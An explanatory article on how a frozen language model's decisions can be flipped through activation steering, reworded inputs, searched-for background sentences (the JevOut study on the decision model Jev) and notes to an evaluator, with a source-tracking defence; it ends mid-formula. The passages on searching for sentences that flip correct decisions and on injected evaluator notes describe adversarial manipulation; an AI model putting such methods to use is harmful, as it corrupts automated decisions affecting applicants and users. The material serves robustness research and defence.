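# Changing a Language Model's Decision Without Retraining It

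## What it means to change a decision without changing the model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. After training it on large amounts of text, developers can use it for many tasks without changing it further. One such task is choosing from a short list of options. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists approving credit, triaging patients and moderating speech among the decisions that AI systems now make or help to make.

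A model can reverse its decision on a particular case without being retrained. Someone can change the input, by rewording the case or adding a sentence to it, or alter the numbers inside the model while it runs. Researchers study both kinds of change to control what models do and to find out how stable their decisions are.

### From text to decision

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) and 32 in Llama-3-8B, a typical research model. Each layer calculates something from the vectors and adds the result to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer calculates. Training sets them, and they stay the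 same from one input to the next. The model computes new activations for every input, and systems rarely keep them.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final activation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. For a yes/no question, only two of the scores matter, so Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, apply the softmax to "Yes" and "No" alone. From here on, a decision means the option that a model selects from a fixed set. Some products, such as the decision model Jev, only return probabilities over given options instead of free text (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, 2026).

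The margin is the log-probability of one option minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose a model that screens loan applications gives a logit of 2.0 to "approve" and 1.5 to "deny". Softmax converts logits to log-probabilities by subtracting the same constant from each, so the margin of "approve" is the difference between the logits, 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. The probability of approval is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 0.62. The model approves the application when the margin is positive, so changing the decision means making the margin negative. With three or more options, the margin has to use the strongest rival, because an option can gain probability and still rank below another that gained more.

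The decision boundary is the set of inputs or internal states at which the margin is zero. Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, calls the points on it flip points and searches for the one nearest to a given input, which gives the smallest change that makes the two scores equal. In one example, a model recommends against bail for an unemployed man of 40 with two prior arrests. The recommendation would change if he were 54 or had no prior arrest, but not if he only had a job. An edited input on which the model would decide differently is called a counterfactual. Age is continuous, so it can be adjusted until the input is exactly on the boundary, but text changes in discrete steps, so an edit will usually land on one side or the other. Activations are also continuous, so they can be adjusted until a case is on the boundary.

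A flip is a change in the selected option between the original run and the altered run. A flip is targeted if the new option is one the experimenter chose in advance, which is harder to achieve than any change when there are more than two options. The flip rate is the share of eligible decisions that flip, and it can't be interpreted without knowing which decisions were eligible and how many attempts each one got. For example, *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes only decisions that the model first got right, and counts a success if any of up to 64 attempts produces the chosen wrong option. The same model would have a far lower flip rate if each decision got only one attempt.

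Some flips are appropriate. If an edit adds that the loan applicant has just lost her income, the model should reconsider. A flip is worrying when it follows an answer-preserving change, which is an edit to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. It is fairly easy to check that an edit to a physics exam question preserves the answer, but for a loan decision or a moral dilemma, someone has to argue that it does.

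### What a frozen model still allows

A model is frozen if nobody updates its weights, either to change the decision or while the model runs. This rules out fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training the model on new examples until it behaves differently. A developer can still train something separate and use it alongside the model.

Xu and colleagues trained a second language model to write background sentences, using records of which earlier sentences had changed the deciding model's margin. Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank the layers at which to intervene for each question, and a simple classifier to predict whether to push toward Yes or No. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, came closer to changing the model itself. They gave it extra prompt vectors that don't correspond to actual words and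 adjusted those vectors by backpropagation, the usual training procedure, without changing any of the model's weights.

Freezing a model's weights is a weaker restriction than it may sound. On models with billions of parameters, the learned vectors of Lester and colleagues matched the performance of tuning all the weights. A helper can also add information of its own. Nelwan and Wicaksono's classifier was trained on labelled answers, and it accounted for most of their method's performance. When it merely chose between two fixed sets of layers, the result matched or beat the ranking network in 19 of 24 comparisons. The results of such methods depend on both the model and the helper, so judging them requires checking what information the helper added.

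### Where to intervene, and who can

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the ways of influencing a trained model into five groups by where they act. One group changes the weights. The other four leave the weights unchanged and act on the prompt, the vectors that represent the prompt, the activations, or the step that turns probabilities into output.

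| Place | What someone changes there | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Wording, background details, order of the options | An applicant (the application only), a user (the prompt), an operator (standing instructions and retrieved documents) |
| Learned prompt vectors | Numbers that stand in for words | Whoever holds the weights |
| Activations | The vectors at one or more layers | Whoever holds the weights |
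| Output probabilities | The cut-off for approval, or a bonus for one option | An operator whose supplier returns probabilities, or whoever holds the weights |

The last row is the simplest case. If a bank's software approves only when the probability exceeds 0.7, the application above becomes a denial. Strictly speaking, only the bank's decision has changed, since the model still produces the same probability.

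Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the other rows with a financial firm whose assistant runs on another company's model and begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. An outside regulator has black-box access and sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs. The firm has grey-box access: it can also inspect the instructions it wrote, the documents the assistant retrieves from, and the logs. Only the model's owner has white-box access, which includes the weights. They write that the firm's position is the most common in practice. A firm in that position can rewrite the prompt but can't edit the model's activations directly.

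The definitions of these labels vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as log-probabilities or activations. The financial firm may not have even that, and being able to see an activation does not mean being able to change it. People can reach a closed-weight model only through an interface such as an API, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Access is mostly not an issue with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it and has the hardware can alter any part of it.

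A loan applicant could try a text edit but could not add a vector at layer 13. Even someone who changes only text benefits from seeing the model's probabilities. If an edit lowers the margin from 0.5 to 0.1, the model still answers "approve", and only someone who sees the probabilities knows that the edit almost worked and can build on it.

### Adding a vector to the activations

Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective, traces the method to 2019 experiments on LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers later displaced. Subramani, Suresh and Peters applied it to transformers in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). For each test sentence, they used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make a frozen GPT-2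 produce exactly that sentence. Each test used at most several hundred sentences, and the search succeeded almost perfectly in the middle layers.

They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and used the difference between the two averages to change the sentiment of other sentences. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, "the taste is excellent!" did not change. At 1.5 the output degenerated into repetition, and at 2.0 it read "the taste is unpleasant." The output changed only once the strength was high enough, as it would if the vector had to cross a boundary.

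Turner and colleagues dropped the search in 2023. They ran the model on one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference to later runs. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) point out that a single pair gives a noisy vector and that the method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. They averaged over many pairs instead, which *From Weights to Activations* (2026), an overview of the field, credits with producing more robust vectors.

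Contrastive activation addition works as follows. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour (c⁺) and once by the letter of the opposite answer (c⁻). Write a(p, c) for the activation at layer L, at the position of the letter c after the question p, and D for the set of pairs. The steering vector is the average difference:

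v = (1/|D|) · Σ [ a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻) ]

On a new input, the software replaces the activation h at layer L with

h + α·v

where α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector. A negative α pushes the other way. Panickssery and colleagues apply the addition at every token position after the user's prompt, and they choose L by trying all the layers; in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 the strongest effects came at layer 13 and its neighbours. Since the two members of a pair differ only in the final letter, one may doubt whether such a vector moves the judgement or just the letter.

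In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of answers that accept correction from developers was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of +1 and 0.45 at −1. For sycophancy, the average fell slightly from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 at +1 and 0.56 at −1. These averages over 50 questions don't show how many answers changed. An average can rise from 0.57 to 0.83 because the model switched to accepting correction on many questions, or because it became more certain on questions where it already did.

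An experiment that changes a model's decision by adding a steering vector needs a control, because adding any large enough vector will disturb the model. The usual control is a matched random direction, which is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector flips as many decisions, the effect can't be attributed to the steering vector's direction.

A model steered by adding a constant vector to its activations is still frozen, because its stored weights never change and its original behaviour returns as soon as the addition stops. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that the addition is nevertheless equivalent to altering a layer's bias, the constant that some layers add to their result, and Turner and colleagues speak of "virtual bias terms". *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) distinguishes adding a vector from removing a direction from the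 activations. Removal is a linear operation, so it can be built permanently into the weight matrices, whereas a constant offset does not depend on the activations and no weight matrix can absorb it. The two accounts are compatible, since a bias is not part of a matrix. I don't think the distinction matters much to whether the model is frozen.

### The arithmetic of one flip

The loan application has a margin of 0.5. If a steering vector lowers the margin by 0.2 for each unit of strength, then at strength 2 the margin is 0.1 and the probability of approval is 0.525, so the model still approves. At strength 2.5 the margin is zero. At strength 3 the margin is −0.1 and the probability is 0.475, so the decision has flipped. The probability fell by only about 15 percentage points in total, and the step that crossed the boundary was no bigger than the earlier ones.

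In general, the required strength is the distance divided by the effect per unit, here 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses the same calculation to find the smallest strength that brings a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in the activations, to a desired probability. The result is exact for the probe but may not be for the model's own decision.

Adding α·v to the activation immediately before the output matrix changes the margin by exactly α times a constant, because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in that activation. The constant depends on v and the output matrix, not on the case. Steering at that point therefore gives one option the same advantage in every case, which is predictable and rather crude. When Subramani and colleagues injected their vectors there, they recovered almost none of their target sentences.

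Further down the stack, the later layers react to the addition. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the steered logits as

LN(h + α·v + R(α)) · Wᵀ

Here W is the output matrix, LN is a normalisation step that rescales the activation, and R(α) is the later layers' total response to the change. Neither LN nor R is linear in α, so "0.2 per unit" is a local approximation that has to be measured. At very large strengths the approximation fails completely, because the added vector dominates the activation and the logits approach a limit that depends on v and not on the prompt. The model may well deny the loan in that state, but it would return the same probabilities for any application.

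At moderate strengths the straight line can hold up well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B yes/no questions about whether it would make various statements, many of them typical of narcissism or psychopathy. They varied both the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt. The log-odds, which for two options are the same thing as the margin, followed

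b + a·m + γ·Nᵏ

with k below 1, so that each further example counted for less. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Text and steering thus pushed on the same quantity and their effects added up: examples that bring an answer near the boundary reduce the strength needed to carry it across.

The pattern held only over a limited range of strengths, between −3 and 3 on some datasets and between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their formula to averages over many questions, which doesn't show that it can predict that this particular application flips at 2.5.

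### Why small random disturbances flip few decisions

If a decision can turn on a shift of 0.5, one might expect models to flip constantly under trivial disturbances. Whether they do depends on how many decisions lie close to the boundary. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, works this out for models that engineers have compressed to save memory, for example by rounding the weights. The decision there is which token the model ranks first, and the margin is the gap between the top two. For small disturbances,

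flip rate ≈ (density of margins at zero × mean size of the shift) / 2

The density is the share of decisions per unit of margin, measured right next to the boundary. Suppose the density is 0.1 and the average disturbance moves the margin up or down by 0.2. Then about 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of decisions are close enough to flip. But half of the disturbances increase the winning option's lead, so only about 1% of decisions flip.

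Felicio tested directly whether half of the shifts go toward the boundary. Across 372 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies, the median share that did was 0.504. The full formula's predictions were within about 10% of the measured flip rates on each of five collections of text. The formula assumes that shifts go both ways equally often, do not depend on the margin, and are small compared with the spread of margins. Rounding each weight to two bits changed between 94% and 100% of decisions.

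Most of these disturbances alter the weights, so the models were not frozen. However, one method compresses stored intermediate results and leaves the weights alone, so Felicio states the argument in terms of logits, whatever changed them. The reasoning should therefore carry over to small undirected changes in text or activations, though the study did not test those and its numbers apply only to compression. The study also measures changed decisions rather than mistakes. At nearly the same flip rate, one way of pruning Gemma-3-4B lowered accuracy on a set of maths problems by 33.3 points and another raised it by 4.8.

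A directed push can move every eligible decision toward the boundary, while a random push moves only half of them that way. If the eligible decisions are the approvals and every shift is toward denial, a shift of 0.2 at the same density flips 2% of them instead of 1%. The larger advantage is usually that a directed push shifts the margin further. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, and in a space like that a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction, so most of its length doesn't affect the margin. A well-chosen vector of the same length changes the margin much more. Once the shift is no longer small, predicting how many decisions flip requires the whole distribution of margins, not just the density at zero. In the loan example, strength 3 lowers every margin by 0.6, so an approval with a margin of 0.5 flips and one with a margin of 0.7 does not.

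## Adding a sentence of background to a decision model's input

Text alone can also push a model in a chosen direction. In autumn 2026 several research groups tested this on Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI. The company released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Its founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the model is meant to make fast decisions that software can use directly.

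### What a decision model returns

A developer sends Jev a text and questions about it. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) describes three types of question: Choice selects from given options, Score places the text on an ordered scale, and Noul estimates the probability that a statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing. In 0.45 seconds, Jev gave a probability of 0.97 to sending the ticket to the billing team, 0.89 to the customer needing a reply that day, and 0.07 to the customer asking for a refund.

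Software can act on these numbers without interpreting a written reply. In an example AI Engineer describes, Jev estimates whether a customer wants a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. A program can also act by itself when the probability is high and pass the case to a person when it is low. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists this pattern as confidence-gated routing.

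Such routing assumes that an answer with a high probability is probably right. TypeSafe AI trains Jev to be calibrated, which means that about 90% of the answers with a probability of 0.9 should be correct. But calibration is a property of groups of predictions, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* points out, and doesn't guarantee any individual answer. Someone who selects or edits the cases can create a group in which far fewer than 90% of the answers with that probability are right. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer.

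Jev also returns a separate confidence score, which is easy to confuse with the probability. For K options, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives it as

c = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where p is the probability of the most probable option. With four options, a probability of 0.9 becomes a score of 0.87. The results below are about probabilities.

Jev already has many competitors. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a community index tracks more than 170 decision models, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) covers one that Microsoft released in October. Some developers take an existing language model and read its probabilities for the option letters, so a weakness in Jev may well exist in ordinary language models too.

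### Searching for a sentence that flips the decision

In JevOut, Xu and colleagues looked for ordinary-looking background sentences that would change a correct decision to a wrong one. They took 100 test questions from each of seven collections, covering exam knowledge, stories, social situations, legal argument, questions with several correct answers and the choice of a software tool. Besides Jev, they tested three small open systems. OpenSourceJev imitates Jev's interface using Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. A plain scorer uses the same weights but reads the probabilities of numbered options. Von is a separate decision model with 395 million parameters.

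Each system first answered the questions without any additions. Only correct decisions were eligible, at most one per question. The target was the wrong option with the highest probability, and it stayed fixed. A second language model, Gemma4-12B, wrote a background sentence and chose where to insert it. Gemma received both the correct answer and the target, and had to make the target more plausible while keeping the correct answer correct. The question, the options and the existing text stayed the same.

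A separate run of Gemma, which was not given the target or any probabilities, checked each sentence and rejected any that didn't fit the text, told the reader what to choose or changed the correct answer. The system under test then evaluated the accepted sentences, and the search computed the target's margin over the strongest alternative. The search added further sentences more often to candidates with higher margins, up to four sentences in total. It stopped after a round in which the target reached a probability of 0.7, or after at most 64 evaluations.

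The margin can show progress before the decision changes, as it did on a question about climate ethics. Jev gave the correct option 0.97 and the target 0.01, so the target's margin was ln(0.01/0.97) = −4.57. Adding a sentence about delayed ecological consequences raised the target to 0.09 and the margin to −2.30, but did not change the decision. A sentence about responsibility spread over billions of people lowered the target to 0.00. A third, about an issue between generations, raised the target to 0.54 and changed the decision. All three sentences fit the topic, and it would be hard to guess in advance which one would work.

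### How many decisions flipped

The table gives the share of eligible decisions that flipped to the target. The writer of the neutral sentence did not know the target. Both kinds of single sentence had to pass the same checks as the sentences in the search.

| System | Eligible decisions | One neutral sentence | One sentence written with the target in view | Search, up to 64 evaluations | Search, target reaching at least 0.7 |
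|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% | 64.3% |
| Von | 328 | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% | 54.0% |
| Plain scorer | 285 | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% | 60.4% |

Jev answered more questions correctly than the other systems, so its eligible set is different. The search also flipped Jev's decisions least often on shared questions. Where both Jev and Von were initially correct, it flipped 58.6% of Jev's decisions and 73.5% of Von's.

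High confidence protected Jev's decisions only partly. In 290 cases, Jev started with at least 0.9 confidence in the correct option. The search flipped 45.5% of these, compared with 87.6% of the cases that started below 0.7. In 36.2% of the 290 cases, the wrong option ended up with at least 0.7. A program that acts without human review whenever confidence is at least 0.7 would have carried out those wrong decisions.

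The rate also depended on the task. For Jev, it was 40.0% in legal reasoning and 85.7% in tool routing. In tool routing, the added sentence went into the user's last message and changed which tool Jev selected, not how readily it would use one. A single sentence written with knowledge of the target was enough to flip 40.0% of the tool choices but only 3.8% of the legal decisions.

These flips were not random variation between runs. Xu and colleagues submitted 100 of the successful inputs to Jev ten more times each, and 97 of them produced the same wrong answer at least eight of those ten times.

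Sentences found on one system often changed decisions on another. Those from the three open systems flipped between 24.2% and 25.2% of Jev's decisions without further search, even though these figures include questions where the original search had failed. Transfer was strongest between OpenSourceJev and the plain scorer, at 44.2% in one direction and 47.8% in the other. Since these two share their weights and differ in how they extract the answer, much of the weakness must come from the underlying language model.

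### What success within 64 attempts means

The 2.2% for a neutral sentence is the closest figure for the rate at which a text flips the decision by chance, though it leaves out changes to any wrong option other than the target. The 61.4% is a poor measure of that rate.

Most of the increase from 16.9% to 61.4% comes from making more attempts. In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues had Gemma write single sentences independently, each starting from the original text, with the same limit of 64 evaluations. This flipped 48.0% of Jev's decisions, so refining promising candidates added 13.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may be due to length, since only the refined texts could contain several sentences.

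In the main search, one added sentence was enough for 41.5% of the eligible decisions. The control, in which every text was a single sentence, raises that figure to at least 48.0%.

Some decisions are much easier to flip than others. In the control, the first accepted sentence flipped 20.9% of them. If every decision had the same 20.9% chance of flipping at each attempt, almost 98% would flip within 16 attempts. Only 39.6% did, and just over half never flipped at any point in the control. A flip rate after many attempts therefore can't be converted into a rate per sentence.

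Other studies measured how often decisions change when nobody searches for inputs that change them. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reformulated medical questions, for example by relabelling and reordering the options, and found that on average about 6% of Jev's decisions changed. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), adding one irrelevant option changed Jev's first choice in 5–6% of cases. Overall accuracy hides such changes. In the medical study, it moved by less than half a percentage point because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) likewise found that reordering the options makes many initially correct decisions wrong while accuracy stays stable.

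Trying several changes to the input raises the rate of changed decisions, even without a search for changes that work. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that renaming or reordering the options changed 2–8% of classifications by Jev and two other decision models. When the tables were also rewritten in six to ten ways that kept all the information, between 19.3% and 33.8% of Jev's decisions changed under at least one rewrite, depending on the task.

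The two kinds of test differ most for confident decisions. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had Jev choose one statement from each of many pairs, then swapped the order of the statements. Jev's choice changed in 36.6% of the pairs where the chosen statement had a probability below 0.5, and in none of the 12,103 pairs where it was above 0.95. This fits the earlier argument that small undirected disturbances only flip decisions near the boundary. A search can try different directions and continue in one that works, so it can also flip decisions that start far from the boundary.

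Which of the two rates matters depends on whether anyone gains from flipping the decision. For a company sorting its own support tickets, the average rate is probably the better guide. If the writer of the text wants a particular outcome and can query the same model, the rate from the search is more relevant. Hiding the probabilities would do little to stop the search. On 140 of Jev's decisions, the search flipped 63.6% when it used probabilities to choose which candidates to refine, and 56.4% when it used only the selected option.

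### Whether the added sentences are evidence

The flips are errors only if the added sentences did not change the correct answer. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.9 and the target has 0.1. By Bayes' rule, an added sentence should make the two equally likely only if it is nine times as likely to be true when the target is right as when the correct option is right, which would make it strong evidence for the target. So either some of the added sentences contained strong evidence, or the models overreacted to weak evidence.

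Xu and colleagues asked three people to judge 250 successful additions from the four systems, mixed with 100 accepted additions that had not flipped the decision. The judges did not know the target or the outcome. By majority vote, 91.6% of the successful additions fit naturally, left the original answer as the only correct one and added no decisive evidence. If the same share holds for Jev alone, counting only those additions would lower its flip rate from 61.4% to about 56%.

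Of the unsuccessful additions, 93.0% passed. This is good evidence that the search did not succeed mainly by getting answer-changing sentences past the checker, since those would have been more common among the successes. It can't show that the judges' standard was strict enough, because they applied it to both groups.

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, applied a stricter check. They ran the JevOut code again on three collections and flipped 125 of Jev's correct decisions. JevOut's instructions to Gemma allow "new specific facts", and a separate language model found such facts in 99 of the 125 flips. Only 24 of the 125 passed that model's full check. Two people then examined 30 randomly chosen flips, and 13 remained valid even though a flip was rejected only if both people rejected it.

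A sentence can pass the check by Xu and colleagues but fail the one by Wang and colleagues. In a murder story, for example, a sentence that gives an innocent character a motive adds a new fact, but the real culprit can still be the best answer. The second study therefore shows that most JevOut flips followed a change in the facts, but not that most were justified. Someone still has to judge whether the old answer is right after the change.

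People may not be able to judge reliably whether added text changes the correct decision. When Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to do this, agreement beyond chance was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.14 after clearer instructions. Xu and colleagues had reported 0.79 for whether the original answer remained correct. The samples and wording differed, but the gap is large enough to make the 91.6% less certain than it looks. This probably matters most for stories and tool choices, where a new detail can easily change what someone should conclude or do.

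A comment can also flip a decision without adding facts. Wang and colleagues tested comments that only argued about information already in the record, for instance by proposing another reading of the question's criterion. A checker discarded any comment that added a fact, and the application labelled the rest as external. These comments flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions to some wrong answer, and 30.1% after an independent check. The confirmed rate was 59.7% for questions about long stories and 17.6% for yes/no questions about short passages. On five other decision models, the unchecked rate was between 47% and 67%.

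If the facts and the question are unchanged and the first answer was correct, a different answer is wrong, however reasonable the argument for it sounded. An argument is a better reason to reconsider when the criterion is vague enough that two answers are defensible, which is probably most common with story questions.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied twelve methods of editing the text or the options to 862 questions with audited answers, and kept only the variants that a review had found to preserve the answer. These variants flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions, while repeating identical inputs flipped 0.17%. From this result and the fact-free comments, it is fairly safe to conclude that a search can make Jev switch away from many correct answers without good reason. The exact share in JevOut remains uncertain.

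### When the option's name overrides its definition

A model's decision can also be flipped without a search or new text. In a typed question, each option has a short name and a definition, such as "yes" for "A human should inspect this run." In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the two options' definitions, so that "yes" stood for "No human attention is warranted." A model that follows the definitions should switch to the other name to keep the same decision. On 1,200 questions about matters like invoices and security alerts, Jev's decision changed in 32.5% of cases. When the options were named 0 and 1, the swap changed 2.1% of decisions, little more than the 1.33% that changed when the researchers repeated identical inputs.

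The effect was larger in Laya, an open decision model, where 76.9% of decisions changed. Laya scored a random "yes" case above a random "no" case 93.8% of the time before the swap and 23.2% after it. Changing the cut-off cannot fix a reversed ranking. Jev scored the "yes" case higher 81.5% of the time before the swap and 58.1% after it, which is close to chance.

Few developers would deliberately define "yes" as "no", but the swap shows whether a model relies on an option's name or its definition. Ordinary accuracy tests can't show this because the name and definition agree, so either one leads to the right answer. Sun and colleagues recommend giving options neutral names and putting the meaning in the definitions. That seems sensible for yes/no questions, but it doesn't always help. When they gave Laya neutral letters on questions with three to sixteen options, its accuracy fell from 56.4%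 to 27.8%.

### Comparison with ordinary language models

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with four ordinary language models at judging which answer to a request is better. On one set of difficult pairs, Jev was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Jev's probabilities were the best calibrated.

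Jev did worse when the answer being judged contained a note to the evaluator. Placing such a note in the worse answer reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts, compared with 0.4% to 2.3% for the four ordinary models. The note reversed less than 5% of verdicts for five other decision models, but 77.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small ordinary model. The weakness therefore depends on the individual model and does not come from returning probabilities instead of text.

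A note to the evaluator is closer to an instruction than to background, so these figures don't predict how the same models would respond to JevOut's sentences. Xu and colleagues showed the problem in Jev and three small systems but did not test any large reasoning model, so we don't know how far it extends to the strongest models.

### A defence that tracks where each statement came from

A filter that looks for suspicious text will have trouble catching a relevant, polite sentence that gives no instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a defence based on the source of the text rather than its content. The application records who wrote each entry and which sources are allowed to change the facts of a case. The model then decides again with entries from only those sources, and the application uses that decision. If the outside text had changed the answer, the application reports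 it. The defence needs at most one extra query.

The method blocked all 75 successful manipulations that Wang and colleagues replayed on Jev, because text that the model never receives can't affect its answer. Prompts that told Jev to disregard the comments, or marked them as untrusted, blocked between 41% and 57% of them. Sending low-confidence answers to a person blocked 64%, but it also sent 26% of Jev's correct decisions on unedited cases to review.

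Authorised sources can still change a decision by adding facts. The software also uses the model to check whether an authorised entry changes the facts or the rule for deciding, and it refers apparent rule changes to a person. In a test with 18 records, this check let through every legitimate change with Jev but held back 45.5% of them with the smallest model.

The drawback is that the software also blocks correct information from outsiders. If a customer points out a real mistake, the decision stays the same until an authorised person confirms the mistake. The guarantee also requires correct source labels and a model that gives the same answer to the same input. Wang and colleagues state that it does not cover the setting of JevOut, where the new sentences are inside the record and carry no label. Loan applications have the same problem, because the applicant supplies much of the record,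 and a decision made without the applicant's statements would be based on little information.

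## Rewording the case: moral verdicts and decisions about people

In JevOut, a program searched for text that would change the decision. Usually, inputs differ without anyone trying to change the decision. Two people describe the same quarrel differently, the same résumé carries one name or another, and a developer puts the instructions before the case or somewhere else. Measuring how often such differences change a decision requires first knowing how often the decision changes when the input is identical.

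### The same prompt, run twice

Running the same prompt twice can give different answers. Part of this variation is deliberate, because most systems pick each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should not vary.

A model's verdict can vary even when the same question is repeated at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers at that setting, repeating every comparison ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping affects how the hardware rounds its sums. These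 rounding differences are tiny, so they should matter mainly where the margin is close to zero. The results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at all, so roughly one comparison in eight produced all the changes.

The share of decisions that change on a rerun differs a lot between studies. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) reran ten decision models and small language models on questions about social groups, and 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions changed. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of 4,116 results differed between two runs, with no differences for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. There is no general baseline, so each study has to measure its own on the models and cases it uses.

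### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all since superseded, chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post doesn't give enough information.

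Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added a trivial detail such as a remark about the weather. Six were persuasion edits, which added a sentence about how the narrator or other people saw the matter, for example that most people thought the narrator had overreacted. Two were point-of-view edits. One retold the post in a neutral third person, and the other kept the first person but removed every reference to Reddit. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

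| Model | Posts where the three original runs disagreed | Surface flips | Persuasion flips | Point-of-view flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column as the baseline and conclude that surface edits mostly stay within it. That baseline is too high, because when three runs split two to one, only one departs from the majority. A disagreement rate of 8.3% therefore means that about 2.8% of single runs depart. A fresh run would depart somewhat more often, since a majority of three is uncertain, but probably still less than 7.5% of the time. DeepSeek's flip rate after a surface edit is even lower than its baseline for no edit, which shows the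 problem. So even a remark about the weather probably changes a few verdicts in a hundred beyond what chance would.

### Whether repetition predicts flips

If flips happen near the decision boundary, posts on which a model wavers between runs should also be the ones where rewording changes the verdict. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 unedited posts 15 times each at a temperature of 0.4. They measured the spread of the verdicts with normalised entropy:

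NE = −(1/log K) · Σ pₖ log pₖ

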